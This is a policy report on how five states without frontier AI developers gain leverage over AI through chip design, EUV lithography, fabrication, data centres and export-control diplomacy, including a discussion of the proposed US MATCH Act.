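# The leverage of Israel, Singapore, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the UAE in international AI governance

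## Five states and what frontier AI needs from them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which write, program and carry out long tasks in almost any subject. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Governing these models means deciding who may train them, what tests they must pass, who may use them and who is responsible for the harm they cause. The US and Chinese governments have the most direct influence over those decisions because they host the developers.

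Neither the United States nor China builds frontier AI alone. A Taiwanese factory made the chips in a typical American AI data centre, Dutch machines printed the circuits on them, and engineers in Israel designed much of the hardware that links them together. One of the largest data-centre projects outside the United States is under construction in Abu Dhabi. Singapore is a computing hub for South-East Asia and often hosts talks on AI safety. None of these five states has a frontier developer. Their position may give them influence over the technology or only a share of the business, depending on what each supplies, who else could supply it and what it could withhold without serious harm to itself.

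### What it takes to build and run a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust those numbers over weeks or months while processing huge quantities of text, images and code. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the key inputs to frontier models are computing capacity ("compute"), algorithmic techniques and data. Techniques and data cross borders easily, but compute is heavy, expensive hardware that needs a building and a power supply, so governments find it much easier to tax, ration or block.

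Accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic of AI models many operations at a time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, charged $5,700 for its flagship accelerator in 2016 and $34,000 for its 2022 model, though the newer chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

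Each accelerator draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven. A data centre with a one-gigawatt supply, the output of a large power station, can therefore run somewhat fewer than a million of them. Such a site costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Because operating costs are so much lower than the upfront cost, the price of electricity matters less to a developer than whether the grid can deliver enough of it soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no fundamental energy bottleneck to continued growth until about 2030, but that judgement covers the industry as a whole and is of little use to a city-state with no room for power stations.

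AI developers also spend most of their money on compute. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* covers three developers whose spending could be broken down, Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. All three spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the growth in the cost of the leading edge at two to three and a half times a year. Few governments, however rich, could keep up with that growth for long. The paper also reports that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

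The remaining input is people. Frontier developers employ few people relative to their revenue (Anthropic earns roughly $14 million per employee), while chip designers employ tens of thousands. Researchers and engineers are the hardest input for a state to keep because they can emigrate, or stay at home and work for a foreign company.

### One accelerator, from design to data centre

Nvidia's Rubin processor, which Nvidia (2026) announced was in full production in March, is a convenient example because its route passes through or ends in all five states.

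Making an AI chip starts in the United States with Nvidia, which designs chips but owns no chip factories. Engineers decide what the chip must do, describe its logic in code, and use specialised software to turn that description into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

Part of the design happens in Israel. Training spreads one model across many thousands of accelerators that must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave expensive chips idle. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist counts four chips in the Rubin platform that Nvidia developed in Israel, all of them for moving data. Globes' *Nvidia CEO presents almost all-Israeli supercomputer* includes a fifth, the Vera central processor, in its count of chips with an Israeli connection. The Israeli engineering teams belong to Nvidia, a California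 company.

The next step, lithography, depends on the Netherlands. A factory turns the layout into photomasks, which work like stencils. It coats a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through the mask, and etches away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines handle the coarser layers and less advanced chips.

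Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. It is a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. Fabrication repeats coating, exposing and etching over hundreds of steps to build up transistors and then the metal wiring that joins them. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is also investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

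An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep its processors from sitting idle. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. Memory now accounts for 63 per cent of the component cost of an AI chip, and it was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. The chip's most expensive component therefore comes mostly from companies based outside the five states, although Micron runs plants in Taiwan and Singapore.

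TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a single package. Its technique, called CoWoS, sets the chips side by side on a shared base so data travels only a short distance. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, leaving little for other accelerator designers.

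Contract manufacturers put the packaged chips into servers. Nvidia named Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, which manufactures mainly in Thailand, in its February 2026 annual filing to US regulators. This stage distorts sales figures by customer location. Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

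The servers finally go to data centres. Most data centres that serve frontier developers are in the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute in late 2025 were all American. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates take part at this stage by hosting data centres and buying servers. The chips are made with Dutch machines in Taiwanese factories whoever buys them, but a developer that cannot build in Abu Dhabi can look for power and land elsewhere.

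### What "middle power" means

Diplomats and scholars commonly call states of this kind middle powers. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the idea to the sixteenth-century Italian writer Giovanni Botero, who placed a class of states between the great and the small. Patrick finds no consensus definition, accepted thresholds or agreed list. Some scholars define middle powers by position, meaning size, wealth and location. Others, as Higgott (2026) recounts, define them by behaviour and apply the term only to states that build coalitions and work through international institutions.

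Which of the five states are included depends on the definition or list used. Patrick suggests that the category of middle powers could include most G20 members, but none of the five is a G20 member in its own right. The Global Summitry Project's *Middle Powers and Middle Power Diplomacy* lists the Netherlands, Singapore and the UAE, but not Israel or Taiwan. Higgott cites a list of "swing states" that includes only Taiwan and the UAE from the five.

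Writers on AI have narrowed the term "middle power". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence its development, use and governance. That definition depends partly on ambition, which is hard to measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria that are easier to check. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

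For the first half of the definition, they count a state as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold in a 2025 Californian law. Published estimates put France, home of Mistral, and Canada, home of Cohere, below this threshold, though both are borderline cases. A state can therefore produce models and still count as a middle power, as Singapore does with SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. The sample includes Israel, Singapore, Taiwan and the Emirates, and it covers the Netherlands through European Union law.

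This definition is too narrow for this report because it locates influence in markets and rules, while Dutch and Taiwanese influence comes mostly from factories. A middle power here is a state that hosts no frontier AI developer but whose industry, market or diplomacy affects how frontier AI is built or governed. All five states fit this broader definition. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but this report treats it as one because it makes and enforces its own laws, including AI rules.

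### The five compared

| State | Chips | Electricity | Skilled people | Seat in international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Designs data-centre networking chips, largely for American owners | Produces its own natural gas; small, isolated grid | Many engineers, a large share of them at foreign companies | UN, OECD |
| Singapore | Memory and older-generation plants, mostly under foreign ownership | Burns imported gas for nearly all its power; very little land | Strong universities, plus recruits from abroad | UN, ASEAN, international network of AI testing bodies |
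| Taiwan | Makes nearly all leading-edge accelerators | Imports nearly all its fuel | Deep pool of chip engineers | No UN seat; WTO and APEC under other names |
| Netherlands | Only maker of EUV machines | Enough generation, congested grid | Engineers at ASML and its suppliers, many from abroad | UN, OECD, and a vote in the EU |
| United Arab Emirates | No advanced factories; buys accelerators under US licence | Abundant gas, plus nuclear and solar | Recruits most specialists from abroad | UN, BRICS |

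"Talent-rich, energy-poor", a common label for states like these, describes Singapore and Taiwan well. Both have far more engineers than their size would suggest and depend on fuel imported by ship or pipeline. Taiwan closed its last operating nuclear reactor in May 2025.

The Netherlands generates plenty of electricity, with a growing share from offshore wind, but it does not have enough cables and substations to carry that power to everyone who wants it. Large users wait years for a connection.

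Israel fits only in part, because its offshore fields supply most of the fuel for its power stations and leave gas to export to Egypt and Jordan. Its constraints are a small grid and scarce land. The Emirates are the reverse case, with cheap energy, a great deal of public money and specialists who come mostly from abroad. This makes them a useful comparison, because they should get better terms than the other four if electricity is the scarce input in AI, and worse terms if skills or machines are.

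### Trade fragmentation and its instruments

Trade fragmentation is the splitting of trade into political blocs through export controls, tariffs, subsidies and investment screening. For example, in January 2025 the US government published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for purchases of advanced accelerators. The Netherlands and Taiwan were in the top tier with other close allies, and Israel, Singapore and the UAE were in the second. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the five states went back to separate arrangements.

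An export control requires sellers to obtain a government licence before selling listed goods, software or services abroad. The United States has applied broad controls on AI chip exports to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the Emirates but not Israel, according to Nvidia's filing. Sales to a buyer with a Chinese parent company also need a licence, wherever the buyer is. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million top-end chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate equals about a third of all the compute in the country.

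The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that other countries make with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools or software, so Washington can restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese customer even if the goods never enter the United States. The best-known target is Huawei, which lost its access to TSMC in 2020 and had to get its chips made elsewhere. A foreign regulator may therefore also have authority over chokepoints on the five states' own territory.

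The United States is using a tariff, normally a way to protect domestic producers, to charge what is in effect a fee on some chip exports to China. Under a licence from February 2026, Nvidia may sell small amounts of its H200 accelerator to certain Chinese customers, provided that the chips are first inspected in the United States. The chips incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country for inspection.

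Investment screening lets a government review and, if necessary, block a foreign purchase of a sensitive company. A Dutch screening law took effect in 2023. The United States has long had a committee that does this, and since January 2025 has also restricted American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies.

### Access, gain and a say in the rules

Governments that talk about their "influence" in AI may want different things, and success in one can look like success in another. The first is access, meaning the ability to buy accelerators and use the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. Access is also the one that most users in a country would notice losing.

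Economic gain, meaning revenue, taxes, jobs and investment, is separate from access and influence. It can conflict with influence, because a state that withholds a product also gives up the sale. Much of what Chatham House finds in national AI strategies concerns access or economic gain: better public services in Singapore, defence and technology exports in Israel, and, in the Emirates, using great-power rivalry to attract investment.

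A say in the rules means being able to change what others decide. Those rules may cover trade, such as who may buy a lithography machine or an accelerator, or the models themselves, such as what a developer must test before release. A government may have real influence over the trade rules and none over the rules for models. Taiwan has the most valuable chip industry of any jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues mapped, but it has no vote at the United Nations.

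Singapore hopes for the reverse, that diplomacy will bring it influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) compares Singapore with South Korea and India and offers a theory of how this could work. Rival great powers cannot see inside each other's AI systems, so they may come to rely on audits and certificates, which a technically capable state that both sides find credible could supply. The theory holds only if the great powers want an intermediary, and a state that controls no chokepoint has little means of making them want one.

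## How dependence becomes leverage

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that losing one stops or greatly slows the stages after it. Trade figures are a poor guide to which countries hold chokepoints. The credit insurer Atradius counts Singapore among the largest exporters of goods used in AI and ranks the Netherlands eleventh, yet nothing Singapore exports is as hard to replace as a Dutch EUV machine.

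The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade dependence becomes leverage in a 1945 book on Nazi Germany's use of trade to gain power over its neighbours. Trade can benefit both sides unequally, and the side that would suffer less if it stopped can make demands of the other.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) model this idea in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*. They define power as the ability to induce a government or firm to do something it would not otherwise want to do. The target compares how it would fare by complying and by refusing. A threat makes refusing worse, and an offer makes complying better. The gap between the two outcomes is the most that anyone can demand, because the target will refuse if complying would leave it worse off than refusing. This report uses "leverage" in the same sense on a smaller scale, to mean the ability to change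 another actor's decision by credibly offering or withholding something it needs.

### Hubs and the authority to use them

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that large economic networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest, so much of the network's money, goods and information passes through them. A state with authority over a hub can watch this traffic to learn about its adversaries, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also cut an adversary off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

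A hub's location gives a state leverage only if the state has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can force it to hand over information or refuse a customer. Farrell and Newman illustrate this by comparing the internet with financial messaging, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both obtain information and cut off customers, so long as they agreed. On the internet, Washington could oblige American companies to provide information but had no domestic institutions for demanding that they shut other countries out. American wealth and military strength were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

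Finance is a discouraging example for small states that host hubs. SWIFT, the main messaging service for banks, is a Belgian cooperative, but the United States has done most to decide when it is used as a weapon. Clayton and colleagues cite it as a foreign organisation that Washington presses into joining its sanctions.

The Netherlands is in a similar position. The Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence, but Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, says American pressure on Europe led to the ban on EUV sales to China, and treats ASML as a chokepoint that Washington controls. TSMC's headquarters and most of its factories are under Taiwanese law, but the US foreign direct product rule applies to those factories too.

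Because of this overlap, the two governments have largely lost the ability to offer China sales that Washington forbids, but they can still, at least in principle, refuse sales that Washington would allow.

Israel, Singapore and the UAE do not meet Farrell and Newman's conditions for the chokepoint effect. Nvidia owns the chips its Israeli engineers design and decides where to sell them. Singapore and the UAE host servers that their owners could put elsewhere, though perhaps more slowly or at greater cost.

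More states may be able to use the panopticon effect. A foundry knows who orders which chips, a lithography company knows where it delivered its machines, and a customs service sees what passes through its port. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Singapore could each collect some of this information through licensing and customs law. Smugglers have moved large numbers of accelerators into China, so these records would be useful to Washington, and a government could ask for something in return for sharing them.

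### Headquarters, factories and control

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) of the University of Cambridge map the chain in much finer detail, dividing it into 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is a distinct input, service or condition, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. They profile 47 countries and territories, including all five states, along with the European Union and the OECD.

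The profiles distinguish two kinds of position. A state has a headquarters-linked position when a firm based there supplies an element, even if the firm makes it abroad. It has a territorial position when the activity takes place on its soil, whoever owns the firm. Switzerland has nine headquarters-linked positions and one territorial position. Vietnam has one headquarters-linked position and four territorial ones, including chip assembly and testing.

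By these definitions, the Netherlands has both a headquarters-linked and a territorial position in lithography, because ASML is based there and assembles its machines there. Taiwan has both in fabrication, packaging and server assembly. TSMC's plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany give Taiwan headquarters-linked positions and the host countries territorial ones. Micron's plants in Taiwan give Taiwan a territorial position and the United States a headquarters-linked one.

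Israel's position in data-centre networking is mainly territorial, because the engineers work there for a Californian company. Israel also has a headquarters-linked position through the foundry Tower Semiconductor. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, places Tower in the supply chain for photonic chips, which carry data as light. Singapore's chip plants are mostly territorial positions because foreign companies own them. The Emirates' main position, data centres in Abu Dhabi filled with imported accelerators, is also territorial.

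Liu and Turobov stress that hosting a firm's headquarters or one of its factories does not by itself give a government control. A state does not own a firm just because the firm is headquartered there, and the firm's foreign plants must obey local law. A country that hosts a factory gains tax revenue and some regulatory power, but a foreign parent company may decide what the factory makes and whether it stays. Control depends on the laws a government has and is willing to use.

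Governments also overlook much of the chain. The Cambridge team reviewed 117 policy and regulatory documents and found that a third of the 137 elements appeared in none of them. A third of all references were to just four elements: public subsidy and investment, standards and governance venues, data governance and hosting, and specialised or national datasets. Policies tended to omit materials, design, packaging and networking hardware. Taiwan and Israel do a good deal of that work, so foreign governments may underestimate how much they depend on it.

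The mapping measures breadth, which is only loosely related to leverage. Several firms that supply the same element count as one position, and so does a monopoly. Switzerland's nine positions may give it less influence than the Netherlands has through lithography alone. Comparing the two countries requires estimating how much the loss of each supplier would hurt.

### What losing a supplier costs

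Clayton and colleagues use a standard model of demand in which a buyer combines versions of an input from several suppliers. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily the buyer can switch between them. If one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to the others, the buyer's purchases from that supplier fall by about *s* per cent relative to the rest.

In this model the cost of a unit of the combined input is

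P = (a<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub><sup>1−s</sup> + a<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub><sup>1−s</sup> + …)<sup>1/(1−s)</sup>

where each *p* is a supplier's price and each *a* reflects how useful its version is. A supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its own term divided by the sum of all the terms. If suppliers with a combined share *w* disappear, the sum therefore shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its old size. Raising that to the power 1/(1 − *s*) shows that the cost of the input rises by the factor

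(1 − w)<sup>−1/(s−1)</sup>

The table gives this factor for several values.

| Share of supply lost (*w*) | Cost factor when switching is hard (*s* = 2) | Cost factor when switching is easier (*s* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| 85% | 6.67 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.78 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.11 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.16 |

A state whose firms supply 90 per cent of an input can make it ten times as expensive if switching is hard, but only 78 per cent more expensive if switching is easier. A state whose firms supply 30 per cent can make it 43 per cent more expensive if switching is hard and 9 per cent if it is easier. Most industries are closer to the 30 per cent case, and *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) concludes that most threats are not powerful.

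They also emphasise that power rises steeply as a supplier nears full control of the market. A target has almost no alternative to a supplier with 95 per cent of the market, but it has meaningful options when the supplier has 85 per cent. They estimate that an alternative with even a 10 per cent share is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. The table shows why, as the cost factor at *s* = 2 falls from 100 to 10 when a rival grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market, but only halves, to 5, when the rival gains another ten points.

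Leverage also depends on how much the buyer needs the input. If a buyer always spends a tenth of its budget on the input and can adjust everything else around it, a tenfold rise in the input's cost raises the buyer's total costs by only 26 per cent (10<sup>0.1</sup> is about 1.26). Clayton and colleagues make a similar assumption for payment services, where it is reasonable. It fits lithography poorly because no amount of other equipment will print a circuit.

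Buyers can make threats too, and the Emirates are more naturally a buyer than a seller. A refusal to buy works by lowering the price the seller receives, so it fails if other customers take the goods. Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas did less damage than intended because China and India kept buying. An Emirati refusal to buy accelerators would be weaker still as long as Nvidia's other customers want more than it can make. The Emirates have more to gain from offering what American developers have trouble finding at home, such as capital, land and a quick supply of electricity.

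### Sole suppliers and stockpiles

The formula fails for a sole supplier, because when *w* is 1 the cost factor involves dividing by zero and becomes infinite. The cost factor is also infinite at any share if *s* is 1 or less, which means that the inputs are complements and production stops when one is missing. IE University notes that Canon and Nikon of Japan compete in DUV lithography, so the model fits it reasonably well. The model does not fit EUV lithography, which has only one maker.

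A chip maker that cannot buy EUV machines can pass wafers through DUV machines more times, accept a lower output of working chips, or make less advanced ones. Its country may also be able to import finished chips. The loss is therefore finite, and equals the difference between what the chip maker would have done with EUV machines and the best of these alternatives. It may be very large, but market shares don't measure it, and governments can disagree about its size in good faith.

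Time also matters because machines last for years, whereas the model treats an input as something the buyer uses up and buys again. A factory with ten lithography machines that planned to add an eleventh loses only an eleventh of its planned capacity in the first year of an embargo, if it can still get parts and repairs. A data centre full of accelerators likewise keeps running after a government stops further deliveries.

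Stockpiles have a similar effect for chemicals and spare parts. A buyer that needs eighteen months to approve a new supplier but has nine months of stock faces nine months without supply rather than eighteen. A user who accesses a model over the internet has no stock, and the provider can end access in days. ASML and TSMC therefore have strong leverage over a customer's future capacity but much less over what the customer can do next month.

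### When a threat is believable

A target will ignore a threat if it expects the supplier to back down. Clayton and colleagues point out that most economic threats hurt both sides, because a supplier that stops selling must find other buyers and may have to accept a lower price.

Dependence becomes leverage only if two conditions hold. Let *L* be the target's loss if the supplier cuts it off, *D* its loss if it does what the supplier demands, and *p* its estimate of the chance that the supplier will carry out the threat. The target gives way only if *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. The supplier will carry out the threat only if lost sales and retaliation would hurt it less than dropping the demand and perhaps looking weak in the next dispute.

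A monopoly increases the target's loss from being cut off (*L*), but not the probability it assigns to being cut off (*p*). If *L* is 100 and the target would lose 20 by meeting the demand (*D*), it should comply when it thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 20%. If *D* is 80, the chance must be above 80%. This suggests that a small state with a strong chokepoint can win modest concessions even when its threat is rather doubtful, but should expect little from an ambitious demand.

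Lost sales are a serious problem for states whose exports depend on a few firms. The IMF (2026) finds that openness exposes the Dutch high-tech sector, especially its manufacturers, to concentrated supply and demand shocks. A large economy could absorb the loss of one company's sales more easily than the Netherlands could absorb the loss of ASML's.

Retaliation does not have to involve the same product. In late 2025 the Dutch government moved to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands, and China responded with export controls on Nexperia's chips. The chips were cheap and simple, but according to the British defence think tank RUSI, the controls disrupted the car industry. Farrell similarly expects that China might withhold rare-earth metals if ASML stopped selling it DUV machines.

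Great powers are better placed for such exchanges because they control many goods and services and can threaten to withdraw several at once. Clayton and colleagues call these joint threats, and proposals for smaller suppliers to pool their leverage rely on the same logic. Great powers can also justify a punishment that hurts them too, because other countries will take their next threat more seriously. Taiwan and the Netherlands make too few threats to build such a reputation.

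A great power may also pressure the firm directly. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by the same three economists, explains why this can be easier than pressing the firm's government. A company considers its own costs and profits, and gives the wider consequences of giving in less weight than its government would. ASML or TSMC may comply with an American demand for commercial reasons before the Dutch or Taiwanese government can bargain over it.

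### Leverage and time

Buyers start looking for substitutes once they see a risk of losing a supplier, sometimes before anyone has threatened them. In the formula, *w* falls as new suppliers enter and *s* rises as customers learn to use them. With *w* at 90 per cent and *s* at 2, a cut-off multiplies the cost of the input by ten. If *w* falls to 70 per cent and *s* rises to 5, the same cut-off raises the cost by only 35 per cent.

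In a well-known example, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. Liu recounts that South Korea responded by building up its own producers to reduce its dependence on Japan. After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia similarly developed a domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which Clayton and colleagues think helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions of 2022 had a rather muted effect.

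Clayton and colleagues used language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for reactions to tariffs, sanctions and export controls. Chinese firms reported responding to American semiconductor controls by spending more on domestic research and development. Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less to China. Spending on research does not guarantee a working substitute, and an EUV machine is much harder to copy than a chemical. But the Dutch institute Clingendael notes claims that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has already made 5-nanometre circuits, which would challenge the assumption that such production requires the latest Western machines.

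A state that uses its chokepoint speeds up the search for alternatives, and the first serious alternative does the most damage to its position. If the state never uses it, buyers may be confident that they will always have supplies, which slows that search but also lowers *p*. Clayton and colleagues argue that great powers often do better by credibly promising to limit their coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave the great powers' networks. The argument seems at least as strong for the Netherlands (ASML) and Taiwan (TSMC), whose positions depend on far fewer products.

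Diversification also hurts other countries. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, also by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, finds that each country can gain by reducing its own dependence, but that when many countries do so without coordinating, they break up trade inefficiently. It estimates that countries could get much of the security they want by diversifying only in the key sectors that great powers dominate. Farrell worries more about a security dilemma, in which every government's attempt to gain or escape a chokepoint makes the others feel less safe and respond in kind.

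Offers should lose their effect more slowly than threats. In the 2025 model, fear of being cut off leads firms to move production home, while the prospect of aid affects what they produce less. A developer that expects cheap power in Abu Dhabi has little reason to spend money avoiding it, but it may still worry that the Emirates, or the United States through its export licences, will change the terms once the data centre is running.

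## Dutch control of lithography machines

ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines gives the Netherlands the strongest chokepoint of the five states. The company has its headquarters and main factory in Veldhoven and needs a Dutch licence to export the machines. The Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019, so the influence the monopoly brings can be judged from several years of decisions.

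### Why one company makes EUV machines

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the photomask's pattern onto a small patch of the wafer, then moves to the next patch and repeats. A chip has dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Engineers call this accuracy overlay, and export rules use it to separate restricted DUV machines from unrestricted ones.

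The finest line that a machine can print in one exposure is about

d = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and *k* depends on the rest of the process but cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which puts the limit at about 36 nanometres. Engineers call them immersion machines because a film of water sits between the lens and the wafer. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5 nanometres and 0.33, for a limit of about 10.

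A chip maker without EUV machines has to expose the same layer several times on a DUV machine, shifting the pattern slightly and risking misalignment each time. China's most advanced factories depend on this method, so American officials worry about immersion DUV machines as well as EUV machines.

EUV light is hard to make and handle. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to make this reliable enough for mass production. Intel, Samsung and TSMC paid for part of the research and bought ASML shares in 2012. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led the lithography market, gave up on EUV. A newcomer would have to repeat that spending and find suppliers of equal quality,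 and would have only a handful of chip makers to sell to.

### American and German parts

ASML designs and assembles its machines but buys most of the components. Zeiss makes the mirrors in southern Germany, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, and ASML builds other modules in Connecticut. Much of the basic research was also American. In the late 1990s a consortium led by Intel paid US national laboratories to develop EUV. ASML gained access to the results and patents by joining the consortium, which the US government did not allow Japanese companies to do.

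US export rules normally cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. American officials reportedly checked the EUV machine against that threshold in 2019 and found that it fell short, so they had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. But Washington can lower the threshold, because it is set by an American regulation. It can also use the foreign direct product rule, which applies whatever the share of American parts, or restrict what a foreign buyer may do with an American component, such as a light source.

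The German parts give Berlin a similar opportunity in principle. But Germany has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and Zeiss and Trumpf would lose their main lithography customer if Berlin blocked exports of the parts.

### Licences since 2019

The Dutch government licensed the sale of one EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2018. The Trump administration lobbied against the sale, and the government did not renew the licence when it lapsed in 2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The argument then moved to exports of DUV machines.

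| Date | Step | Who wanted it | What the Netherlands received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government lets the EUV licence lapse | United States | No announced concession |
| September 2023 | Newer immersion DUV machines need a Dutch licence | United States, after talks that included Japan | Control of its own licences; similar Japanese rules for ASML's competitors |
| January 2024 | The government withdraws part of a licence for two DUV models | Reportedly the United States | No announced concession |
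| September 2024 | Two older immersion models need a Dutch licence | United States, which already required its own | ASML applies to The Hague instead of Washington |
| April 2025 | Some measuring and inspection equipment needs a Dutch licence | The Dutch government cited its own security assessment; US rules already covered similar tools | No announced concession |

The Netherlands added these two models to its own control list in September 2024, but this did little to change what ASML could sell. In October 2023 the United States had cut the American-content threshold to zero for the two models when shipped to advanced Chinese factories, so ASML needed an American licence to ship them there. The US rule exempted countries that controlled the same machines themselves, so the Dutch listing returned licensing to the Netherlands, along with some discretion over individual cases. In December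 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which suggests that cooperation had won some leniency.

The European Union had little part in these decisions. EU law sets a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each member state issues its own licences and may add goods to protect public security, as the Dutch government did in 2023. The United States therefore needed to negotiate with only one fairly small government.

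### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both US parties proposed replacing this negotiated arrangement with a deadline. Their stated aim is to stop adversaries buying chokepoint equipment that they cannot build themselves, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts. The sponsors are also concerned that sales by ASML, Nikon and Canon leave American equipment makers at a disadvantage, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

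The bill first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). U.S. agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories that the controls should cover. The equipment list would have to include every immersion DUV machine, regardless of its overlay. Meanwhile, diplomats would ask allies to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, the agencies would either certify that all the allies had done so or name those that had not and apply U.S. controls to equipment from those countries. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies already changing their rules.

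The controls would cover foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or chips presumably made with American technology. ASML would therefore have little prospect of avoiding them by replacing American parts. Existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies would be exempt. The law would expire after five years.

The restrictions on servicing are the more disruptive part of the bill. It defines servicing to include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice. The April text required agencies to refuse all such work at the listed Chinese factories, including on machines that ASML had sold legally years earlier.

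Representative Michael Baumgartner, the House sponsor, then offered a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gave allies 240 days and required a licence for servicing instead of banning it. It also required officials to write to the chief executives of allied equipment makers, setting out their obligations and the penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) page *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

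By July the measure's supporters were trying to attach it, along with two measures on AI chips, to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law. Stanciuc notes that support grew in November after press reports of suspected Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, which was unrelated to ASML.

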